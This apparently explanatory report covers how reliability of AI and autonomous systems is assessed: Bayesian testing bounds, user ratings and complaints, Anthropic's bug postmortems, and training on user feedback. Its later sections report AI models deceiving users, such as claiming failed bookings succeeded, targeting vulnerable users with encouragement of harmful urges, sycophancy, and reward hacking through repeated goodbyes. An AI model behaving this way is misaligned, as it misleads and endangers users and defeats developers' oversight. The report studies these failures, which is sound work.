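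Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the whole system so that it does not depend on near-perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other protection as well. If a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses and a separate check misses one such error in 1,000, one dangerous error gets through per million uses. A developer could support each of the 1-in-1,000 figures with about 3,000 trials without a failure. But the combined figure holds only if the system and the check fail independently, and inputs that are hard for one are often hard for the other. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, combining separately written programs improved reliability by much less than independence would imply.

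### Conservative Bayesian inference

Since a feasible test adds little, the prior matters a great deal. In a 2025 talk, Strigini (2025) gave an example in which 90% of new airliner models have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, but 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger on a newly certified model accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Nearly all of this risk comes from the 10% doubt. A bad model would soon have an accident, so early safe flights quickly remove that doubt. After 500 safe flights, the risk on the next one falls to about 7 in a million.

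A full prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, is hard to justify. Assessors often pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when there have been few or no failures, the curve's shape can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by having the assessor state only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε". Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

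Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for the claim that a car's failure rate is below a target p. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is no worse than a stricter engineering goal, ε. In the worst case, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the target, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. After n miles without a death, confidence in the target is at least

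C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the distance needed is

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao, Salako and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of that rate. They calculated the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%. The other two rows follow from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that they match human drivers |
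|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs almost the same distance as in the RAND calculation. One who starts out 90% confident needs only a quarter of that distance, or 69 million miles. But those miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of it still comes from whatever justified the initial 90%.

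Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on simulations, on verification of simple safety systems that can stop the car, and on how similar systems turned out. Evidence from similar systems is hard to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if n earlier products from the same process all met the goal, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90% confidence requires eight successes in a row. Those eight products must closely resemble the new one, and somebody must have shown that each met the goal, so the original problem has to be solved for every one of them. For a new kind of language model with few similar predecessors, 90% confidence in a very low rate of serious failure would be difficult to defend.

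Without further evidence, the method can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, no matter how long the test runs. It also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that each mile is independent of the others.

### When the log omits the type of failure

A calculation is conservative only with respect to the evidence the assessor puts in. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a conservative calculation can give an overconfident answer if the failure log is too coarse. The paper considers a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. A detailed log records which of these happened, while a coarse one records only that the monitor failed.

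Detailed and coarse logs lead to the same result until a failure occurs, but a single failure can make the results very different. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. To get back to 95% confidence, an assessor with a detailed log needs around 10 trillion more correct decisions, about a thousand times as many as an assessor with a coarse log. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would almost never make that type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough.

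The difference arises because a good monitor might fail occasionally in one way and hardly ever in the other. An error of the rarer type is therefore strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. An assessor who knows only that something went wrong can't draw this conclusion, but can repeat the calculation for every possible split of the failures between the two types (three splits for two failures) and take the lowest confidence.

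These numerical examples use extremely strict targets and deliberately sceptical priors, so the factor of a thousand doesn't carry over to other systems, but the practical lesson still applies. A chatbot operator who logs only "bad answer" cannot tell a needless refusal from dangerous advice, and should not expect cautious statistics to make up for the missing detail.

Salako and Muhammad also considered an assessor who doubts that the monitor's decisions are independent. As correct decisions accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of correct decisions may mean that the monitor is good, or only that the car has spent a long time in easy conditions.

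### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop and colleagues asked how much further a system could run with an acceptably small chance of any mishap, and called that distance the confidence horizon. This is a more modest goal than proving a failure rate for the system's whole life. It suits a staged rollout because each safe stage extends the horizon and so helps to justify the next, larger stage.

In the simplest version, the assessor gives a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it does have one, it fails with an unknown probability q on each use. After a number of safe uses, the probability that a further number will also be safe is

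R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past]

The calculation uses whichever q makes R smallest. If q were large, the fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and if q were tiny, the fault would be unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst value lies in between. With P at 90%, the assessor can be 95% confident that the system will run without a mishap for three times as long as it already has.

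Suppose the shop's assistant must never reveal one customer's details to another, and a simple program, separate from the language model, blocks access to other people's records. The shop is 90% sure that this program has no fault. After ten days with 1% of customers, the assistant has handled 5,000 conversations without a leak, and the horizon is another 15,000, enough for three days with 10% of customers. If those also pass without a leak, the total is 20,000 and the horizon is another 60,000, enough for a little over two days with half of all customers.

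Without the prior, the same 5,000 conversations would support a much weaker claim. The 3/n bound would put the leak rate below 0.06%, which still allows about nine leaks in the next 15,000 conversations.

For a fleet of vehicles, the horizon in calendar time depends on how fast the fleet grows. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, the horizon is five times past operation, which requires prior confidence of about 92%. If the fleet stays the same size, one safe year supports the next five. If new vehicles join at a steady rate from the start, one safe year supports only about 1.45 more, because a larger fleet completes the same amount of operation in less time. In another example, the horizon was 7.2 years after five years of steady growth. Quadrupling production cut it to 4.5 years, and it took about three more years to recover.

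The method requires that neither the system nor its use changes, which Bishop and colleagues think is realistic for a vehicle that does one job in a mine or a factory. They think the method could also cover a car's early months on public roads, between updates. Future uses must also resemble past ones, and the first 1% of customers may not be typical. The prior is hard to justify for a large language model, because nobody could seriously claim a 90% chance that it has no faults. A version of the method allows a very small failure rate instead of zero, but it works only over periods short enough for that rate to add little risk.

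A single accident destroys this confidence completely, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a safe system should not have had an accident yet. Later it becomes a weakness, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents.

### How much old evidence survives an update?

After an update, the developer has to decide how far the old version's record applies to the new one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended their method to this case. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. How much farther the new version must drive depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

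| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor has a 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version must drive more than a quarter of the original mileage. With a 20% doubt, it needs more miles than the old version did. In that case, discarding the old evidence and starting again with 69 million miles would take less driving, but only if the developer can directly defend 90% prior confidence that the new version meets the engineering goal. The higher figure starts from a weaker assumption, that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

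A longer record for the old version doesn't always help either. Beyond a certain mileage, the old version looks so safe that the result of the calculation depends mostly on the remaining doubt that the new one might be worse.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that stays the same while the conditions around it change. In their example, the car has driven in a city through the winter, and an assessor wants to make a claim about its reliability in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor is 84% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding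 the thousand winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 90%, and more winter driving adds hardly anything. The numbers are illustrative, and they leave software updates to future work.

Developers of language models change their systems often, and they rely mainly on a regression suite for evidence that a new version is no worse. If the new version has no serious failures on 960 test items, the 3/n bound puts its serious failure rate below about 0.3%. That is useful for common faults, but it can't show whether a one-in-a-million failure has become a one-in-10,000 failure. If the shop updates its assistant every week and can't show that each version is at least as safe as the last, it has at most 350,000 conversations as evidence about the current version. Even if staff checked every conversation and found no serious failure, they could claim with 95% confidence only that the rate was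 below about one in 117,000.

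## What do user reports reveal, and what do they miss?

The shop's staff can check only 500 of its 50,000 conversations a day. For the other 99%, the shop relies on customers to recognise failures and report them. If customers recognise a fifth of failures and report a tenth of those, the shop gets one complaint for every 50 failures. It also gets complaints about correct answers, such as when the assistant rightly refuses a refund. So when complaints rise, the assistant may have got worse, or customers may have become better at spotting its mistakes or more willing to complain.

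### Ratings

Users rarely press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers for nine weeks as they used an internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model built into the health records of an academic medical centre, where staff rated 1.6% of 74,729 interactions. Residents (doctors in training) used the system often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more often. If the system got worse only for residents, its ratings might hardly change.

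Staff at the medical centre could give a thumbs-down to a correct answer because it was too long or didn't suit their work. Unell and colleagues trained a program to predict these rejections, along with rejections of wrong answers, before the model answered. Using only the text of the question, the program had an AUC of about 0.62. Adding the person's job and department, and which of two models would answer, raised this to 0.72. This suggests people in different jobs have different standards, although the answers may also have been worse in some departments.

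Dissatisfied users are often more likely to leave a rating. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied, and suppose a dissatisfied user is k times as likely to rate as a satisfied one. The share of ratings that are positive is then

q / [q + k(1 − q)]

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were good, when the corrected estimate was 83%. For both figures to be right, users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. If they were only three times as likely, the same ratings would mean that 61% of answers were good, and the ratings alone can't show which ratio is correct.

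Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, group conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. They also supply rough prior estimates of how often users click thumbs-up and how much more often they click thumbs-down. In tests with simulated ratings, this method's estimates of quality were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 points for the plain average. Without the prior estimates, the method was off by 22 to 33 points. The tests used GPT-4 scores as the true quality, so they do not show how well the method estimates real users' satisfaction.

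Ratings can also be too generous. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an automated interviewer asked people about a chatbot conversation they had just finished. Many gave a perfect 5 when asked for a rating, but their other answers often implied a 1 or a 2. So ratings may be too low when only volunteers give them and too high when the developer asks everyone.

Users cannot mark down an error they don't know about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users who had visibly come to believe something false gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Those who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, such as by sending a message it drafted and regretting it, gave one less often than average. A language model classified the conversations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so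 the results don't show which reply users liked. They do suggest that a high rating is poor evidence of accuracy, which matters even more if a developer uses ratings to train the model.

### Written reports and behaviour

An engineer can learn what went wrong from a written report, but many reports are too vague to help. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained feedback, some as brief as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users to find out why. The obstacles included difficulty checking an answer and explaining what was wrong with it. They then built an interface designed to remove these obstacles, and 20 people who tried it gave more and better feedback than they did in ordinary ChatGPT. So a developer can get better reports, for example by asking which sentence was wrong,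 but a user who has no reason to doubt an answer still won't report it.

Users who never fill in a feedback form still give feedback through what they say to the model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) count a message as negative feedback if the user rephrases a request, points out a mistake, corrects it or asks for something the answer left out. In 34 conversations they labelled by hand, nearly every user message from the fifth onwards contained feedback. This is far higher than the 4% above, partly because the definition is broader and the conversations are longer. For example, a request to label the axis of a chart counts as feedback even if the user only just thought of it. Praise was rare, and some of it came from users pleased that the model had complied with a harmful request.

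Software finds these signals less reliably than people do. When Liu and colleagues had a small language model label the same kind of conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Nam and colleagues looked for emotion instead and found it in about 8% of turns, with negative emotion seven times as common as positive. Their program agreed with human readers 75% of the time. Developers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to use the assistant again in the following month (a correlation of 0.15).

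Abandonment is even harder to interpret, because a customer who leaves after one answer may have solved the problem or given up. The shop can look at what happens next, such as whether the customer phones about the same order, but someone who believes a wrong answer behaves just like someone who got a right one. If the assistant still says "30 days" after the refund period drops to 14, the customer may thank it, leave a thumbs-up and find out three weeks later that it's too late for a refund.

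In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users show no sign that something has gone wrong. They used Claude to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Often the user left. In other cases the model answered a different question than the user meant, or gave a false answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

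The 79% overstates how often people fail to react, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so never replied to the answer. In longer conversations the figure was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and they report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so this is only weak evidence of how people react to today's models.

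### Three bugs in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

On August 5, a routing fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. On August 29, a routine change to the company's load balancing made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, but took until September 16 to extend the fix to most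 of its platforms.

A wrong setting introduced on August 25 caused another fault. Answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code sometimes had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

On August 26, engineers released new code for choosing each next word of an answer. They removed a workaround added in December 2024 because they thought they had fixed the problem behind it. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a compiler, the software that translates their code for the chips, and without it the system sometimes discarded the most probable next word. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They withdrew the code from the model Haiku 3.5 on September 4. On September 12, after noticing user reports that fitted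 the same bug, they also withdrew it from Opus 3.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and spot checks and released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the right final answer. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change, which looked routine.

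Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. An engineer might know that answers had got worse but be unable to see the prompts needed to reproduce the fault. Engineers also received no transcript from users who left without reporting a bad answer.

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so *Who's in Charge?* had to rely on rated conversations to study changes over time. It found that the share of these conversations that could distort users' beliefs or decisions grew during 2025. It could not determine whether Claude's behaviour had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

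Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its production systems, and better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

### Why the overall complaint rate can miss a bug

Anthropic could not at first distinguish the August reports from normal variation in feedback, and the shop could have the same problem. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 normally brings a complaint, and a bug makes complaints ten times as likely in 2% of conversations. Total complaints would rise by only 18%.

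| Conversations | Number a day | Complaints before the bug | Complaints with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 49,000 | 49 | 49 |
| Affected | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 50,000 | 50 | 59 |

Total complaints rise by only 18%, from 50 a day to 59. If complaints arrive independently, the daily total varies by about √50, or 7, so more than one ordinary day in ten would bring 59 or more. Among the affected conversations, complaints rise from one a day to ten, which would happen by chance only about once in nine million days.

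Waiting a week helps a little, because the shop would then have about 413 complaints instead of 350, which is too large a difference to blame on chance. But a sale or a postal strike could also raise complaints by 18% for a week. That increase would also appear in conversations the bug doesn't affect, so the shop should compare complaint rates by software version, feature and user group.

If a share s of conversations has a bug that makes complaints k times as likely, the overall complaint rate rises by a fraction s(k − 1). For a bug that makes complaints 10 times as likely, the rate would rise by about 7% if the bug affected 0.8% of requests, and by 144% if it affected 16%. Anthropic has not published its complaint rates, but the routing fault could have gone unrecognised for weeks and then caused a sudden jump in complaints in this way.

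Breaking down the results works only if the shop has recorded the category that matters. It also creates more chances for false alarms, although a tenfold rise in complaints in a group of 1,000 would exceed even a very strict threshold. Very small groups remain a problem, because if the bug affected ten conversations a day, even a tenfold rise would produce only one complaint every ten days.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

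In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again reported that quality had dropped. Anthropic explained on April 23 that it had made three changes to the product around the underlying models, but had not changed the models themselves.

The first problem began with user feedback. In February, Anthropic had set Claude Code to reason at high effort by default, and some users complained that it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On March 4, the company lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company responded by making the setting easier to find. Most users left it at medium, which could have meant they were satisfied or had never thought about it. After more complaints, Anthropic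 restored the higher default on April 7.

On March 26, engineers tried to make it cheaper and faster to resume a Claude Code session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains why some users' usage allowances ran out unusually fast.

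The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and the company would have had to look at those sessions separately to see the problem in its complaint rate. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed its reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

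On April 16, Anthropic released its Opus 4.7 model with an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. This instruction, mentioned earlier, had passed weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic does not state how many items the test had, but by the earlier calculation, even a test with several hundred could easily miss a drop of three percentage points.

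Complaints came from people who had used Claude Code at different times and with different features, so together the complaints looked like a general decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and published the results. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms she described match the causes the company found. Her analysis was much better evidence than a post that says only that the tool feels worse.

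Public complaints are less reliable about causes than about symptoms, because a user can observe that Claude has become forgetful but not why engineers changed the code. One commenter, for example, suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money and was using speed as an excuse. One angry post can also prompt others, so 100 complaints on a forum are not 100 independent observations.

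Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It will run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the product's instructions, and keep testing the effect of each line. Changes that might make Claude less intelligent will get broader tests, a soak period and a gradual release. The company is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. With that context, Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted old reasoning, but Opus 4.6 did not.

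### Did user feedback work?

In both years, users noticed a decline that Anthropic's tests had missed or the company had underestimated. Anthropic says that people who sent reports from inside Claude Code or posted reproducible examples made the 2026 repairs possible. Their complaints also prompted the broader tests that exposed the 3% drop.

Fixes that relied on user reports also took weeks. The routing fault lasted 30 days before the first fix, the lower reasoning default 34 days and the memory bug 15. By contrast, when about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail outright on June 16, 2026, the company announced an investigation six minutes later and resolved the problem within about two hours, according to Claude Status' *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Software can count requests that return an error, but a poor answer doesn't return one.

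Better feedback would not have removed all the delay. Users objected to the lower default soon after March 4, and Anthropic already knew what it had changed, so it spent most of those 34 days deciding what to do. With the memory bug, it spent much of the time finding the cause. The routing fault was the only problem that Anthropic did not recognise in users' reports for most of the time it lasted.

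We can't tell from these cases what share of faults users catch, because the public learned of them only after users had noticed something. To find the faults users miss, a developer has to check a random sample of all conversations. If the shop's staff choose their 500 conversations at random, about ten a day will come from the affected 2%, whether or not the customers noticed anything. But this means reading conversations that customers didn't report, which Anthropic's privacy rules restrict.

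## What happens when user ratings are used to train the system?

So far the shop has used ratings only to find faults. It could also use them to train the assistant, so that each new version gives more of the answers customers like. But customers may like a wrong answer, and training will then make the assistant give more answers of that kind.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward signal

To train on ratings, a developer collects answers that users have rated and records each thumbs-up as 1 and each thumbs-down as 0. A second program, called a reward model, learns from these records to estimate the probability that a user will like a given answer. The developer needs this program because during training the assistant writes new answers that no user has seen. The assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring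 answers more likely. This step is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward signal.

Suppose the shop's assistant can answer questions about late refunds either plainly, by stating the rule even if the customer won't like it, or agreeably, by looking for a reason to say yes.

| Kind of answer | Correct | Thumbs-up from customers who rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 60% |
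| Agreeable | 75% | 70% |

Customers prefer the agreeable answer because they can't yet tell when it is wrong. If the assistant starts out giving each kind of answer half the time, its accuracy is 82.5% and its approval is 65%.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has strength τ and the only reward is the probability of a thumbs-up, ideal training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by

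e^((0.70 − 0.60)/τ)

With τ at 0.05, the odds of the agreeable answer rise by a factor of about 7.4, so the assistant gives it 88% of the time. Approval rises to 68.8% and accuracy falls to 76.8%. A weaker penalty would lower accuracy further.

More ratings would not prevent this, because the reward model already predicts correctly what customers like. An A/B test based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would need about 2,400 ratings per version to detect the rise in approval, and it would favour the less accurate version. A million ratings would only make the shop more confident in the wrong choice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same point mathematically. It assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and concludes that sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) comes from the preferences people express, not from errors in modelling them.

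### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI, the April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of users and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

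The refund example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. If the shop's reward is a weighted average of accuracy and approval, the plain answer scores higher than the agreeable one as long as approval has less than 60% of the weight. Suppose approval starts at 30% and two changes each add 20 percentage points. Either change alone raises it to 50%, which leaves the plain answer ahead, but both together raise it to 70%, which puts the agreeable answer ahead. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights or results from testing the update without the new signal, so its account does not show how much the ratings contributed. It described its explanation as an early assessment.

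The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk and sycophancy is against its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts and launched the update.

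The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from user feedback and internal monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm and started the full rollback on Monday.

The offline evaluations failed because they did not measure sycophancy well enough. The A/B test was more misleading because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model had improved. A larger A/B test would have had the same flaw. Only the hands-on testing found a sign of the problem, and OpenAI overrode it when deciding to launch. *Sycophancy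 and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) gives a partly cultural explanation. It says that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure, and that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of scores to weigh against a few people's impressions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and made behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests are the most direct remedy for what went wrong in April. Volunteers may help less, since the users in the A/B test also liked the update.

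### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy with GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, an online table of benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for its successor gpt-5-main and 4 for the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early live tests of gpt-5-main.

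Newer models can still be sycophantic, and users may still prefer them that way. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with four sets of instructions. The table shows how often it agreed with the user's stated view on one test, and how accurate it was on another after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's view | Accuracy under pressure |
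|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with the model and 198 get its feedback on emails they had written. A fourth version was supportive but could still offer gentle criticism. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the version with no instructions and the two sycophantic ones. The quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

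Training on these ratings would therefore push the model away from its most accurate version. A developer would also be unlikely to notice from the ratings that one version almost always gave in to pressure. But the participants rated discussions and writing advice, not answers to the factual questions, so they may have objected to the way the accurate version disagreed with them. An assistant that corrected people more tactfully might get better ratings.

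Sycophancy also comes from sources other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly published models at each stage of training. After learning from examples of good answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose much more, from 81.8% to 93.5%, in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

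These results weaken the common view that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, and they suggest that removing ratings from training would leave much of the problem in place. However, the models learned from a fixed set of comparisons between answers. A service that keeps training on its own users' approval could make a model much more sycophantic, so the results do not show that live ratings are harmless.

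### Experiments with simulated and real users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

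In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when these users were only 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them to act on their urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The harm would barely show up in an average over all users.

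Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's scores on public safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The simulated users were not typical of real ones, and Williams and colleagues describe one of their settings as unrealistic. The experiments show that training on user ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

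A model can target certain users only if it can tell them apart from others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied a model that could not. They trained a small model to please simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and readers vote. With each 10-percentage-point increase in validation-seekers among the training users, the model cleared about 3 to 4 percentage points more of the posters whom readers had judged to be at fault. Training without validation-seekers barely changed the share of these posters it cleared.

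The model became more willing to take anyone's side, though it got no worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. Asking for honesty barely helped. The rate at which the model cleared posters who were at fault rose by 11 points when they asked it to say if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. Standard tests of sycophancy did not detect the change.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, the result was closer to what Williams and colleagues had found. The model sided with users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of other users. A chatbot that remembers its users may have enough information to do the same. In its review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it generally did.

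*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages. Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted reaction had alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

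| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, which probably explains much of the gain. But people also tend to send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result of training on these hearts, the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. The middle version showed no such repetition, but its gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

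### Retraining a coding model every five hours

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to the model's work. It had earlier used the same technique on Tab, another of its models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor converts users' behaviour into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update.

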